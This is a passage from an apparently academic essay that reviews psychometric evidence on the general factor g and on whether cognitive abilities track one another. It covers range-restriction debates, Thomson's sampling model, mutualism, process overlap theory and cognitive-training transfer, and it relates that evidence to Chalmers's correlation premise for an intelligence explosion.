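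Suppose a test correlates at 0.50 with job performance among all the applicants for a job, and the firm hires the half with the highest scores. The standard deviation (the usual measure of how widely scores are spread) is then only 60% as large among the people hired as among the applicants. If r is the correlation among applicants and u is the ratio of the two standard deviations, the correlation among the people hired is

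ru / √(1 − r² + r²u²),

which comes to 0.33 here. The test is as informative as before about applicants, but the firm can observe only the performance of people it hired. An analyst who knows u can run the formula backwards to recover 0.50.

In 2022, Sackett, Zhang and colleagues argued in *Revisiting Meta-Analytic Estimates of Validity in Personnel Selection* that psychologists had been applying this correction where it did not belong. In most studies, researchers test a firm's existing employees, whom the firm hired by some other method, such as an interview. If interview scores correlate at 0.50 with test scores and the firm hires the better half of its interviewees, the spread of test scores among employees is still more than 90% of the spread among applicants, so there is little to correct. Analysts can usually calculate u only for studies that test applicants, but they had been applying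 the large corrections from those studies to all the studies, about 80% of which tested existing employees.

Sackett and colleagues' revised estimate was 0.31. They acknowledged that they had made the mistake themselves and taught it to their students. In a follow-up article, they report that some practitioners were relieved, because they had never been able to reproduce the high published figures in their own firms.

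Others think the old figure was about right. Ones and Viswesvaran (2023), in *A response to speculations about concurrent validities in selection*, object that Sackett and colleagues reasoned about how much restriction there ought to be instead of looking at the data. Most of the studies behind the revised estimate used one battery, the US Employment Service's General Aptitude Test Battery. Its manual gives the standard deviation for every sample, and Hunter had found these to be about two thirds of the standard deviation in the working population. Ones and Viswesvaran argue that the restriction is real whatever its cause, which could include people leaving jobs that do not suit them or getting promoted out of the sample. They recommend the following estimates, which also correct for errors in measuring performance:

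| Type of job | Studies | Uncorrected | Corrected for direct restriction | Corrected for indirect restriction |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Professional and managerial | 36 | 0.32 | 0.58 | 0.74 |
| Setting up complex machinery and similar work | 17 | 0.32 | 0.58 | 0.73 |
| Technical and skilled | 151 | 0.26 | 0.49 | 0.66 |
| Semiskilled | 201 | 0.21 | 0.40 | 0.56 |
| Unskilled | 20 | 0.13 | 0.25 | 0.39 |

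The correction for direct restriction applies if employers selected people by the test itself, and the correction for indirect restriction applies if they selected by other things related to it. For professional and managerial jobs, g accounts for a tenth of the variance in performance before correction, a third after correcting for direct restriction, and more than half after correcting for indirect restriction.

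Oh, Le and Roth (2023), in *Revisiting Sackett et al.'s (2022) Rationale Behind Their Recommendation*, also criticised the decision not to correct studies of existing employees. Cucina and Hayes, in *Rumors of general mental ability's demise are the next red herring*, argue that a lower figure leads to several paradoxes and that the dispute over this battery began well before 2022. In *A reply to commentaries on revisiting the design of selection systems*, Sackett and his colleagues agree that correcting is sound in principle when the necessary information is available. The two sides disagree about whether it is available for these studies.

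Newer data have lowered the estimate further. *A Contemporary Look at the Relationship Between General Cognitive Ability* (2023) combined 153 samples from this century, totaling 40,740 people. The average correlation was 0.16 before correction and 0.22 after. Ones and Viswesvaran, commenting on an earlier version of this analysis, suspected that the studies were unrepresentative because most experts considered the matter settled by 2000, and the researchers who still published on it may have had contrary findings or a new test to promote.

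Steel and Fariborzi (2024), in *A Longitudinal Meta-Analysis of Range Restriction Estimates and General Mental Ability*, offer a different explanation for the decline. They analysed 649 correlations from four periods and found that applicants for the same occupation have become more alike in their test scores. This seems to be because employers increasingly demand degrees, so applicants have already been selected by their education in much the same way. In the most extreme comparison, the variance that general ability explained fell from 42.3% to 2.6%, equivalent to a fall in the correlation from 0.65 to 0.16. Corrections for range restriction within current applicant pools are minimal in about three quarters of cases.

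If they are right, the correlation between ability and performance fell because society sorted people differently, not because ability became less useful for the work. Two capacities can correlate strongly in one population and hardly at all in another. For an employer, the relevant population is the people who apply. The correlation premise covers a much wider range of ability, so in principle the corrected figures are more relevant to it. But correcting to the whole population means estimating how well people would do jobs they have never had. For surgery, the correction assumes that the pattern found among surgeons continues in a straight line down to people who could never have finished medical school. An argument from human correlations to far more capable machines has to make the same kind of assumption in the upward direction.

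*In defence of cognitive ability testing* (Kulikowski, Cucina and colleagues, 2025) argues for using these tests in hiring and admissions. *Validity of constructed‐response situational judgement tests in health professions education*, a meta-analysis of a different kind of test, calls the size of the corrections "actively debated". It puts the increase at 0 to 30% under Sackett's approach and at 30% to over 70% under the critics' approach.

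The correlation premise depends less on the exact average than on the trend from simple jobs to complex ones. In the table above, ability correlates more than twice as strongly with performance in professional jobs as in unskilled ones before any correction, so the trend does not depend on the disputed one. Designing machines is about as complex as work gets, so on this evidence it should be among the occupations in which g matters most.

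Performance is hard to measure, however. Most studies rely on supervisors' ratings, and supervisors may be impressed by cleverness that doesn't improve results. When Vinchur and colleagues combined studies of salespeople in 1998, general ability correlated at 0.40 with supervisors' ratings but only 0.04 with actual sales. Measures tailored to the job also tend to predict performance better than general ones. In Sackett and colleagues' revised ranking, the best predictors are job-specific measures such as structured interviews, tests of job knowledge and samples of the work. Ones and Viswesvaran reply that general ability is a major cause of job knowledge, which may well be true. But ability would then affect performance through learning, and people with equal ability can have learned very different things.

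### Science, creativity and leadership

Chalmers lists science as one of the target capacities. Tests predict scientific training better than they predict discoveries, at least partly because grades are much easier to collect. An English study tested children at 11 and followed them to their national examinations at 16. It found that g correlated with results in all 25 subjects, from 0.77 for mathematics to 0.42 for art.

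The correlations are lower at the graduate level, where range restriction is severe. *Scientific Impact and Its Role in Scientific Reasoning* reviews studies of the Graduate Record Examination (GRE), which American universities use to select graduate students and which correlates highly with IQ. In two studies of first-year graduate students in psychology, grades correlated with the three general parts of the test at 0.18 to 0.32. A meta-analysis covering many fields found correlations of 0.34 to 0.38 after correcting for range restriction and unreliable measurement. The correlation was higher, at 0.45, for the GRE's subject tests, which examine knowledge of a particular field.

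| What general ability tests predict | Uncorrected | Corrected | Source |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Quality of a beginner's first program | 0.71 | | Prat and colleagues |
| Graduate grades in psychology | 0.18 to 0.32 | | *Scientific Impact and Its Role in Scientific Reasoning* |
| Graduate grades in many fields | | 0.34 to 0.38 | *Scientific Impact and Its Role in Scientific Reasoning* |
| Job performance, twentieth-century studies | | 0.51 | Schmidt and Hunter |
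| Job performance, revised estimate | | 0.31 | Sackett and colleagues |
| Job performance, studies since 2000 | 0.16 | 0.22 | *A Contemporary Look at the Relationship Between General Cognitive Ability* |

A good student is not necessarily a good scientist. People earn good grades by mastering what others have found, while research also requires them to choose questions nobody has answered and to persist when the first attempts fail. The gifted children's later publications are closer than grades to what Chalmers had in mind, and test scores helped modestly to predict those publications.

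Creativity is harder to measure. Psychologists often ask people for unusual uses of an everyday object, such as a brick, and score how many ideas they produce and how original these are. Both these scores and creative achievement outside the laboratory have a positive but fairly weak correlation with IQ. The results depend on how the tasks are scored, since someone who lists many obvious uses for a brick is fluent but not creative in any sense that matters for science or art.

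Intelligence also correlates positively but modestly with leadership. In 2004, the psychologist Timothy Judge and colleagues combined the available studies and concluded that the link was considerably weaker than researchers had thought. This is partly because a person becomes a leader only if others accept them as one. Followers may favour someone who seems intelligent over someone more intelligent, and they may not follow a person whose reasoning they cannot understand.

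### Happiness, wisdom and myside bias

Within a given country, people with high IQ scores report being only slightly happier than other people, if at all, even though they tend to have several of the things that people want. Income, for example, correlates with IQ at about 0.40, and people with higher childhood scores live longer on average. Perhaps high scorers compare themselves with more successful colleagues, or perhaps happiness depends mostly on temperament and relationships. Either way, a capacity can be among the things people care about most and, like happiness, have very little to do with g.

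Psychologists disagree about how to measure wisdom. Paul Baltes and colleagues in Berlin developed a method in which people think aloud about a difficult problem in somebody's life, such as a 15-year-old girl who wants to leave home at once and marry. Trained raters judge whether the answer considers the girl's circumstances, differences in values and how much remains uncertain. Performance on these problems has a modest positive correlation with intelligence. Other researchers use questionnaires in which people describe their own outlook, and the results correlate less with test scores. One weakness of questionnaires is that a foolish person may sincerely report being wise.

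The correlation between intelligence and wisdom is hard to interpret when people are tested by thinking aloud about a stranger's problem. A fluent speaker with a large vocabulary may sound wise, and intelligence tests also measure vocabulary. The same person may not act wisely when their own marriage is in trouble.

Myside bias is the tendency to favour evidence and arguments that support one's own side. The psychologists Keith Stanovich and Richard West ran several tests of whether more intelligent people are less prone to it. In one experiment, they told some American students about a German car that was far more likely than other cars to kill people in the vehicles it hit, and asked whether the United States should ban it. They told other students about an American car with the same record and asked whether Germany should ban it. Students were more willing to ban the German car, and the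 bias was about as strong among those with high SAT scores as among those with low ones.

This result is surprising because intelligence helps with many other reasoning problems, especially when people know they should set their opinions aside. A clever person can use the same skill to find flaws in the other side's case or excuses for their own. A reasoning test doesn't measure what a person wants to achieve by thinking about a question.

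### From two correlations to a third

It is tempting to reason that if good designers tend to have high g, and people with high g tend to be good at science, then good designers must tend to be good at science. This does not follow. To see why, let D be design ability and H a target capacity, and rescale both, along with g, so that each has a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. If D correlates with g at a, and H correlates with g at b, then

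D = ag + √(1 − a²) u

H = bg + √(1 − b²) v,

where u and v are the parts of D and H that have nothing to do with g, rescaled in the same way. The square roots are there so that D and H still have a variance of 1.

For variables scaled like this, the correlation between D and H is the average of their product. Multiplying out the two right-hand sides gives four terms. Two of them contain g multiplied by u or by v, and these average zero because u and v are uncorrelated with g. The average of g² is 1, which leaves

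correlation of D and H = ab + √((1 − a²)(1 − b²)) × (correlation of u and v).

The last correlation can be anything from −1 to 1. So the correlation between design ability and the target can lie anywhere in the range

ab ± √((1 − a²)(1 − b²)).

For instance, if a is 0.6 and b is 0.3, the product ab is 0.18 and the square root is 0.76, so the correlation lies somewhere between −0.58 and 0.94. It is 0.18 only if u and v are uncorrelated, meaning that g is all that design ability and the target have in common. The next table keeps a at 0.6 and tries other values of b. Its last column gives the correlation between u and v that would cancel the contribution of g.

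| Target's correlation with g | If only g is shared | Lowest possible | Highest possible | Correlation of u and v that cancels g |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1 | 0.06 | −0.74 | 0.86 | −0.08 |
| 0.3 | 0.18 | −0.58 | 0.94 | −0.24 |
| 0.5 | 0.30 | −0.39 | 0.99 | −0.43 |
| 0.8 | 0.48 | 0.00 | 0.96 | −1.00 |
| 0.9 | 0.54 | 0.19 | 0.89 | none |

A positive correlation is guaranteed only when ab is greater than the square root. Squaring both sides and cancelling a²b² gives a² + b² > 1, which is a demanding condition. If a is 0.71, the correlation between fluid reasoning and beginners' programming, b has to be greater than 0.70. The correlation for school mathematics is high enough, but the one for professional work is high enough only with the most generous correction, which raises it to 0.74. Even then, the guaranteed correlation between programming and professional performance is only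 0.05. With Sackett and colleagues' estimate of 0.31 for jobs in general, it could be anything from −0.45 to 0.89. These calculations are only illustrative, since the formula strictly requires all three correlations to come from the same group of people.

The extremes of the range are unlikely, since it is hard to imagine two human capacities being perfectly opposed once g is controlled for. But when the target is only weakly correlated with g, a slight opposition is enough to make the overall correlation negative, as the first row of the table shows. Such opposition could arise because learning to build machines takes time away from friends, or because people who find machines fascinating are less interested in leading others. On the other hand, good health or well-educated parents might improve both capacities for reasons unrelated to g, which would make the correlation higher than ab.

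Programming ability and language aptitude are correlated even after accounting for fluid reasoning. In the Python experiment, fluid reasoning explained 50.1% of the differences in program quality, and language aptitude explained a further 8.7%. That is 17% of what fluid reasoning left unexplained, which corresponds to a correlation of about 0.42 between the parts of program quality and language aptitude that are unrelated to fluid reasoning. An estimate based only on their links to fluid reasoning would have understated how closely programming and language aptitude are related. Learning this required measuring both in the same people, which few researchers have done for design ability and the capacities on Chalmers's list.

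Human data therefore support the correlation premise most strongly for capacities close to design, such as mathematics, technical learning and complex professional work. The case for science is reasonable, since scientific training correlates with general ability and some of the same gifted children went on to publish research or hold patents. The case is weaker for creativity and leadership, whose correlations with g are modest enough for an opposing influence to cancel them. For wisdom, the strength of the case depends on the measure. Happiness and freedom from myside bias correlate so little with g that it gives hardly any reason to expect better designers to have more of either. Chalmers's alternative, that better designers might be able to create happier systems without being happier themselves, needs a different kind of evidence.

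## Models that produce a general factor without a general ability

The implications of the human correlations for the correlation premise depend partly on what produces them. Spearman attributed them to a common cause, a single general ability. But the same correlations can arise if tests draw on overlapping sets of small abilities, if abilities help one another grow, or if a few kinds of attention limit performance on many tasks. These explanations lead to largely the same predictions about which people will do well on which tests, but to different predictions about how raising one ability would affect the others.

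### Overlapping samples of small abilities

In 1916 the British psychologist Godfrey Thomson used dice to show that test scores can show Spearman's pattern of correlations without a general factor. In the later, simpler version of his theory, the mind contains a large number of independent elements, which he called bonds. Thomson left open what a bond was. It might be an inherited gene, a piece of information or a little habit of thought. Each test draws on a random sample of the bonds, and a person's score is the sum of their strengths on those bonds.

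Suppose there are N bonds, each with a variance of 1 across people, and none of them correlates with any other. Test A uses a share p of the bonds and test B a share q. The variance of a sum of independent quantities is the sum of their variances, so the scores have variances of pN and qN. Only bonds that both tests use can make the scores vary together. Because the samples are random, a share p of B's bonds will also be among A's, which makes pqN shared bonds. The correlation is this number divided by the product of the two standard deviations:

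r = pqN / (√(pN) × √(qN)) = √(pq).

If there are 1,000 bonds, and test A uses 500 of them and test B uses 320, the tests have about 160 in common. The product of the standard deviations is √500 × √320 = 400, so the correlation is 160/400 = 0.40. That is higher than the average correlation between real mental tests, even though the bonds are all independent.

The formula √(pq) equals √p × √q, the correlation between two tests that depend on a single factor with loadings of √p and √q. Thomson's tests therefore pass the four-test check for a single factor, which the Wechsler battery failed. The general factor corresponds to the sum of all 1,000 bonds, which correlates with test A at exactly √p, but this sum is only a total of bonds that all matter equally.

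In *A gaggle of g's*, Tredoux (2025) takes the equivalence as a reason to doubt that Thomson had an alternative to Spearman. Tredoux argues that if every bond is available to every test, the bonds are just general ability cut into pieces, and that this assumption, rather than chance, produces the correlations. Tredoux also finds the model implausible as a description of thinking. The steps of a complex problem depend on one another and something has to organise them, so a mind can't solve the problem merely by using more bonds.

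Tredoux is right that the total number of strong bonds would be a reasonable measure of a person's general ability. The difference from Spearman matters when someone deliberately changes a mind. Someone who improves all 500 bonds that design ability uses also improves half of those that a target capacity uses. But someone who improves only the 340 that the target doesn't use will raise design ability and leave the target unchanged. As long as those 340 bonds can keep improving, design ability can rise indefinitely this way, so loose tracking fails. Nobody could predict this from the correlation of 0.40 among people.

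### Shalizi's simulation

The statistician Cosma Shalizi simulated a version of Thomson's model in *g, a Statistical Myth* (2007). The simulation had eleven tests, the same number as an older Wechsler battery. Each test used a random number of abilities from a shared pool of 500, plus up to 500 more that no other test used. There were 2,766 abilities in all, independent and equally variable. Shalizi gave 1,000 simulated people random levels of each ability, calculated each test score by adding up the abilities the test used plus a little noise, and ran an ordinary factor analysis on the scores.

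One factor explained 47.8% of the variance, with loadings from 0.42 to 0.96, although only three of the abilities contributed to all eleven tests. A second factor was not needed by a standard statistical test. Shalizi then repeated the simulation a thousand times with new assignments of abilities to tests, and one factor explained 29% of the variance on average. This is near the bottom of the range Shalizi gives for real tests, a quarter to two thirds, and below the 40–60% that Conway and Kovacs regard as typical. So random overlap can produce a general factor of realistic strength, but it usually produces a weaker one.

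Shalizi acknowledges a more serious mismatch, which is that a single factor fits the simulated scores too well, whereas real batteries also need group factors. Shalizi suggests that a less uniform way of sampling from the pool might fix this. The model was meant to show that a strong general factor is not evidence for a general ability, since thousands of unrelated abilities can also produce one. It was not meant as a serious description of thought. A single cause may exist, but factor analysis can't establish that it does. Shalizi compares the method to a stopped clock, which gives no evidence of the time even when it happens to be right.

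### Treating a factor as a thing

The palaeontologist Stephen Jay Gould made a related charge in *The Mismeasure of Man* (1981). He accused psychologists of reification, which means mistaking an abstraction for a thing. In his view, they had treated the result of a calculation on test scores as something inside the head.

Gould's charge is fair against anyone who infers a general ability from the factor alone. But such an ability could still exist, because some factors do correspond to real things. *Network Models for Cognitive Development and Intelligence* (van der Maas, Kan and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of reading several mediocre thermometers in many places. A factor analysis of the readings would yield temperature, which is real and causes the readings. The paper contrasts this with an economic index, which summarises how companies are doing but doesn't make any of them succeed.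 Factor analysis can't show whether a factor is a cause, like temperature, or a summary, like the index, so deciding between them takes other evidence. Gould's charge also doesn't undermine the correlations or the predictions that rely on them, since even an index can be a good basis for a forecast.

Even showing that the factor is real would not establish the correlation premise. Shalizi ran a factor analysis on the attributes of different car models and found that the leading factor was roughly the size of the car. This factor correlated positively with horsepower, length, width and price. Size is a real property of cars, but engineers can still build a more powerful engine without making the car longer.

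### Abilities that help one another grow

Van der Maas, Dolan and colleagues (2006), in *A Dynamical Model of General Intelligence*, borrowed their explanation from ecology, where species in a lake may help one another to thrive. They call it mutualism. A child with a good short-term memory finds it easier to learn new strategies, for example, and better strategies make more efficient use of memory. The rate at which ability i grows is

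dxᵢ/dt = aᵢxᵢ(1 − xᵢ/Kᵢ) + aᵢ Σ Mᵢⱼxⱼxᵢ/Kᵢ,

where the sum runs over all the other abilities j.

Here xᵢ is the current level of ability i, and aᵢ determines how fast it grows. Kᵢ is the level it would reach without help from other abilities, which depends on things like the size and speed of the relevant parts of the brain. The first term describes growth without help. This growth is slow at first because there is little to build on, then speeds up, and stops when xᵢ reaches Kᵢ. The second term is the help from other abilities, and Mᵢⱼ is how much ability j helps ability i. The values of M are the same for everybody. The limits K differ from person to person and are independent of each other, so someone with a high limit for memory is no more likely than anyone else to have a high limit for reasoning.

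To see where the correlations come from, consider an adult whose abilities have stopped growing. Setting the growth rate to zero and simplifying gives

xᵢ = Kᵢ + Σ Mᵢⱼxⱼ,

so each ability ends up at its own limit plus the help it gets. In the main simulation, there are 16 abilities and every Mᵢⱼ is 0.05. If S is the sum of a person's 16 abilities, then xᵢ = Kᵢ + 0.05(S − xᵢ), or 1.05xᵢ = Kᵢ + 0.05S. Adding up the 16 equations gives 1.05S = T + 0.8S, where T is the sum of the person's limits. Therefore S = 4T, and

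1.05xᵢ = Kᵢ + 0.2T.

The abilities correlate because each includes the term 0.2T. If each limit has a variance of 1, the right-hand side has a variance of 2.04 and the covariance for any two abilities is 1.04, so their correlation is 1.04/2.04 = 0.51. Van der Maas and colleagues got correlations close to 0.5 when they simulated 1,000 people, and one factor accounted for all the correlations. They got nearly the same result from a common-cause version, in which the abilities did not help one another but the limits themselves correlated at 0.5.

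T is an index in the same sense as the economic one. One person may have a high T because their limits for memory are exceptionally high, another because their limits for language are, and a third because none of their limits is low. The correlations remain even if some values of M are zero or slightly negative. If each ability helps those in its own group more (0.08) than those in other groups (0.02), the simulated scores also show group factors with a general factor above them, as real scores do.

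Mutualism is much more favourable to the correlation premise than Thomson's model. In the simulation, the limits average 3, and mutual help raises the abilities to an average of 12. If a designer raises one limit from 3 to 30, then by the last equation that ability rises from 12 to about 43 and each of the others from 12 to about 17. Strict tracking fails, since one ability grows 3.6-fold and the others only 1.4-fold. Loose tracking still holds, because the shared term 0.2T grows without bound and, with these values of M, no ability can end up below a sixth of any other, however lopsided the limits are.

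This depends on the help continuing at the same rate far above the human range, where it might reach a limit, and on which ability helps which. *Why Do Bi-Factor Models Outperform Higher-Order g Factor Models?*, which defends a network view of intelligence, notes that influences between abilities need not run both ways. If scientific ability helped people become better designers, but not the reverse, the two would still correlate, but raising design ability would not improve scientific ability. A loading on g would not reveal the direction of influence. In van der Maas and colleagues' simulations, a process had the highest loading in one case because it strongly influenced all the others, and in another because all the others strongly influenced it.

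### Attention as a bottleneck

The psychologists Kristof Kovacs and Andrew Conway proposed process overlap theory in 2016. Like Thomson, they think that tests correlate because they draw on overlapping processes, but they specify what kind. Some processes serve one type of material, such as words or shapes. Others, which they call executive processes, control attention, for instance by keeping a goal in mind or shutting out distractions. Many different tasks need executive processes, though no single process is necessary for every task.

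In Thomson's model, a person can make up for any weak bond with a strong one, but in process overlap theory, strong spatial processes can make up only for weak spatial ones, not for weak executive ones. Conway and colleagues express this by multiplying probabilities. Suppose someone has a 90% chance of managing the spatial part of a spatial puzzle and a 50% chance of managing the part that requires attention. Their chance of solving the puzzle is 0.9 × 0.5 = 45%. Perfect spatial processes would raise it only to 50%, whereas a 90% chance of managing the attention part would raise it to 81%. Because executive processes also limit performance on verbal puzzles, people with better ones tend to do better on both kinds of puzzle.

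Conway and colleagues simulated 1,000 people, each with 200 independent processes, 50 of them executive. On average, verbal and spatial questions each drew on six executive processes, and reasoning questions drew on fourteen. The resulting scores fit the usual hierarchy of verbal, spatial and reasoning factors below a general factor, g, and the reasoning factor was the closest to g. This fixes the main fault in Shalizi's simulation. Three unrelated kinds of executive process each explained about 16% of the variance in g, so g was not a measure of any one of them. Kovacs and Conway (2019) conclude that IQ is an index of specific abilities and does not reflect a general one.

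A bottleneck would also explain why abilities seem to correlate less among more able people. If someone's executive processes rarely fail, most of their mistakes come from processes specific to each kind of test.

If the theory is correct, better executive processes would improve a wide range of capacities, but only up to a point. A machine that gets the verbal part of a task right 30% of the time will never succeed at the whole task more than 30% of the time, however good its attention becomes. Its performance on that task would not even loosely track its design ability unless something also improved its verbal processes. If only the processes specific to design improved, other capacities would not benefit.

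### The case for a common cause

Supporters of a general ability also have evidence from outside factor analysis. They have proposed mental speed, working memory, brain size, neuron efficiency and mitochondrial function as what g measures. Several of these correlate with test scores. Tredoux puts the correlation between brain size and intelligence at about 0.4 among adults, and working memory capacity correlates strongly with g, especially with reasoning about new problems.

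There is also genetic evidence. Twin studies suggest that largely the same genes influence different cognitive abilities, a finding known as generalist genes. Trzaskowski and colleagues (2013) think neuroscientists have neglected this finding partly because it rests so heavily on twin studies, and they set out to test it with a method that uses only DNA. The psychologist Arthur Jensen also found that the tests with the highest loadings on g tend to be the most heritable.

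The other accounts can explain much of this. In Thomson's model, tests that share bonds also share the genes that affect those bonds. Shalizi points out that if each small ability is heritable, any weighted sum of them will be heritable too, including a factor that corresponds to nothing in the mind. Under mutualism, a gene that raises the limit of one ability indirectly raises all the other abilities. Jensen's finding is harder to explain. Van der Maas and colleagues could reproduce it only by letting the genetic influences on different limits correlate slightly (0.01 to 0.09), and they admit that such correlations undermine the idea of their model.

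Jensen and Hans Eysenck also objected that overlap fits some correlations badly. For example, repeating digits forwards and backwards seem to require nearly the same processes but correlate only modestly, while some tests that look unrelated correlate highly. Van der Maas, Kan and colleagues doubt that these observations are robust. Mutualism can explain them in any case, because one ability may have helped another develop in childhood even if adults no longer use the two together.

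The main weakness of the common-cause account is that nobody has found the cause. Brain size, with a correlation of 0.4, accounts for only 16% of the variance in intelligence. Van der Maas and colleagues say the best way to refute mutualism would be to find a variable that correlates perfectly with g, and nobody has found one in a century of searching. This doesn't rule out a common cause, which might be hard to measure or consist of several properties that go together. But the evidence so far fits several broad influences better than a single one.

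Even a common cause would not guarantee that the correlation premise is true. If design ability loads 0.7 on g, raising g by one standard deviation raises design ability by 0.7 standard deviations. A target capacity with a loading of 0.6 would rise nearly as much, but one with a loading of 0.1 would hardly change. About half of the variance in design ability would also be unrelated to g, and designers who improved only that part would not change any other capacity. A common cause would, however, give designers a single property they could raise to improve many capacities at once.

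How one interprets g can also change what one expects of a particular capacity, such as theory of mind, the ability to work out what other people think and feel. In 2018, Coyle and colleagues concluded that differences in theory of mind among students were due to little more than g. Navarro, Goring and Conway (2021), in *The Relationship between Theory of Mind and Intelligence*, reanalysed an enlarged version of the data, with 278 students who had taken the ACT, an American college admissions test. They treated g as an index and asked which parts of the ACT were responsible for the link with theory of mind. The link seemed to depend on the language-based parts, English and reading, rather than on general ability alone. If so, a designer who improved by getting better at mathematics would not necessarily understand people any better. However, the researchers measured theory of mind by asking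 students to choose words for the emotions in photographs of eyes and to interpret short stories, so the link with language may partly reflect these tests.

### Tests between the accounts

Correlations between tests cannot show whether Thomson's model or Spearman's is correct. Bartholomew, Allerhand and Deary showed in *Measuring mental capacity* (2013) that the two models are statistically indistinguishable, although they imply very different things about how the brain works. Van Bork and colleagues criticize research on general factors in intelligence, personality and mental illness on similar grounds. When rival models fit almost equally well, small chance variations in the sample can determine which theory appears better supported.

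Some researchers use network models, which link tests directly instead of through a hidden factor. The links are partial correlations, which measure how two tests correlate when all the others are held constant. Van der Maas, Kan and colleagues found that a network fitted data from a Wechsler battery better than a hierarchy with g at the top. *How to compare psychometric factor and network models* (2020), written after a dispute with the psychologist Dennis McFarland over such comparisons, reanalysed Wechsler data and again favoured networks. It also found much the same network in different samples, so the links are unlikely to be accidents. But a network can link any pair of tests, so it may fit better because it captures small similarities between particular tests, whether or not a general ability also exists.

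It is more informative to follow people over time. Kievit, Lindenberger and colleagues (2017), in *Mutualistic Coupling Between Vocabulary and Reasoning Supports Cognitive Development During Late Adolescence*, tested whether vocabulary and reasoning help each other grow. *Mutualistic Coupling Between Vocabulary and Reasoning in Young Children* (2019) compared their results with those for younger children, in whom mutualism predicts stronger effects:

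| | Adolescents | Younger children, first interval | Younger children, second interval |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Vocabulary to later gains in reasoning | 0.20 | 0.33 | 0.45 |
| Reasoning to later gains in vocabulary | 0.16 | 0.22 | 0.28 |

All the differences are in the predicted direction, and most are statistically significant. *Mutualistic coupling of vocabulary and non‐verbal reasoning in children* (2022) found effects of 0.13 to 0.28 between the ages of 7 and 13, in a sample that included children with language disorders.

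These results are the best evidence for mutualism, but they come from observational studies of children. If vocabulary is a better sign of general ability than a single reasoning test is, it will predict later gains in reasoning even if knowing more words doesn't help anyone to reason. Similar doubts apply to Ren and colleagues (2026), who followed 160 Chinese schoolchildren and concluded that fluid intelligence and the ability to learn associations reinforce each other. *Inconclusive mutually reinforcing effects between associative learning and fluid intelligence* (2026) reanalysed the findings with simulated data and judged the evidence inconclusive.

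Mutualism also implies that abilities start out unrelated and become correlated as children develop. Gilles Gignac tested this in *Dynamic mutualism versus g factor theory* (2013), using data from 5,200 people aged 2½ to 90. The general factor grew only slightly stronger up to about age 10, and much or all of the increase seemed to come from differences in the number of tests at each age. This result may still be consistent with mutualism, because in one of van der Maas and colleagues' simulations, the general factor reached its full strength before average ability had begun to rise. Most of the strengthening could therefore happen before age 2½, which makes the theory harder to test.

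Process overlap theory has done less well in direct tests. If several separate executive processes produce the correlations, each should explain a part of g that the others do not. Troche, von Gugelberg and colleagues (2021) tested this in *Do Executive Attentional Processes Uniquely or Commonly Explain Psychometric g* by measuring sustained attention, selective attention and the speed of simple decisions in 228 adults. All three were related to g, but they explained the same part of it, which is closer to what a common cause would produce. Conway and colleagues' reanalysis of three earlier data sets also went against the theory, because only one of the three executive functions made a separate contribution. They attribute this to the way the earlier studies measured attention. Troche and colleagues allow that other executive processes might behave as the theory predicts.

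The accounts are compatible, and van der Maas, Kan and colleagues have combined them in a single model. In this model, abilities help one another develop, tests draw on several abilities at once, and a few processes, such as working memory, have more influence than the rest. Each of these mechanisms probably plays some part, but it is not known how much each contributes, because the existing tests of the accounts are too weak.

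### When the correlations should persist

The correlations between tests remain even if there is no general ability. Next year's schoolchildren will have the same kind of brain as this year's and will develop in much the same way, so those who do well on one test will still tend to do well on others. Whether g is a cause or an index therefore makes little difference to predictions about people like those already tested. It matters when the conditions behind the correlations change, because an index does not itself cause abilities to correlate.

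There are signs of such a change in Austria. *Increasing IQ Test Scores and Decreasing g* (2024) compared groups who took the same intelligence test in 2005, 2011 and 2018, and found that scores rose while the correlations between the parts of the test weakened. *Generational IQ test score changes and the positive manifold of intelligence* (2025) found that scores on eleven of twelve subtests rose among Austrian air force pilots and air traffic controllers between 1992 and 2016, but the correlations stayed about as strong. The air force selects these people strictly for high ability, so they may not be representative. If the weakening among ordinary Austrians is real, the strength of the correlations must depend partly on how people learn, work or take tests, because a population's genes change little in thirteen years.

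## Whether changing one human ability changes the others

An intelligence explosion would consist of deliberate increases in design ability, so studies that change one ability and then measure the others provide more direct evidence about the correlation premise than comparisons between people do.

Suppose a person's memory score is the sum of two parts, one from childhood health and one from memory practice, and their reasoning score is the sum of the same health part and a part specific to reasoning. If the three parts are independent and equally variable, memory and reasoning correlate at 0.5, so people who are one standard deviation above average in memory are on average half a standard deviation above average in reasoning. But if memory practice raises everyone's memory by one standard deviation, their reasoning doesn't change. If better childhood health raises memory by the same amount,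 reasoning rises by a full standard deviation. Predicting the change in reasoning from the correlation would give half a standard deviation, which is wrong in both cases.

### Training working memory

Working memory, the capacity to hold information in mind while using it, is an obvious ability to try to improve because it correlates strongly with reasoning. One common exercise is the 2-back task, in which people watch a sequence of items and respond whenever an item matches the one two places earlier. Psychologists call it near transfer if practice also improves performance on a similar task, such as the 3-back, and far transfer if it raises scores on a very different one, such as an IQ test.

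Gobet and Sala (2022), in *Cognitive Training*, review the evidence on far transfer from working-memory exercises, video games, music lessons, chess and games that involve physical exercise. Their main evidence is an analysis that combined 14 earlier meta-analyses, with 21,968 participants in total. The average far-transfer effect was 0.12 standard deviations, or just under two IQ points. Many of the studies used a passive control group, which did nothing special between the two tests. People who have trained for weeks may do better on the second test because they expect to. An active control group guards against this by doing another demanding activity that its members also expect to help them. When Gobet and Sala included only studies with active control groups and corrected for publication bias (positive results being published more often), the average effect was 0.00.

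| Training | Participants | Any control group, uncorrected | Active control group, corrected |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Working memory | Typically developing children | 0.13 | 0.01 |
| Working memory | Adults | 0.12 | 0.00 |
| Working memory | Older adults | 0.13 | 0.01 |
| Action video games | Adults | 0.08 | −0.01 |
| Music | Typically developing children | 0.19 | −0.02 |
| Chess | Typically developing children | 0.13 | 0.01 |
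| Exercise games | Older adults | 0.15 | −0.02 |

The figure for chess comes from only three samples. But the averages for the different kinds of training differ no more than chance would produce, so there is no sign that one kind works and the others don't. Near transfer, by contrast, occurs even in studies with active control groups.

Researchers disagree about whether the type of control group matters. Au and colleagues compared the two types across many studies and found no meaningful difference. Gobet and Sala object that this analysis counted some studies more than once and mixed near transfer with far transfer. They too find little placebo effect in near transfer. *The Effects of Working Memory Training on Brain Activity* cites a meta-analysis in which the type of control group made no difference, but the paper also describes abundant evidence against transfer. In *Adaptive working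 memory training does not produce transfer effects*, the control group practised versions of the same tasks that did not get harder as people improved, and the training that did get harder still had no wider benefit. The dispute is therefore mostly about whether the true effect is tiny or zero.

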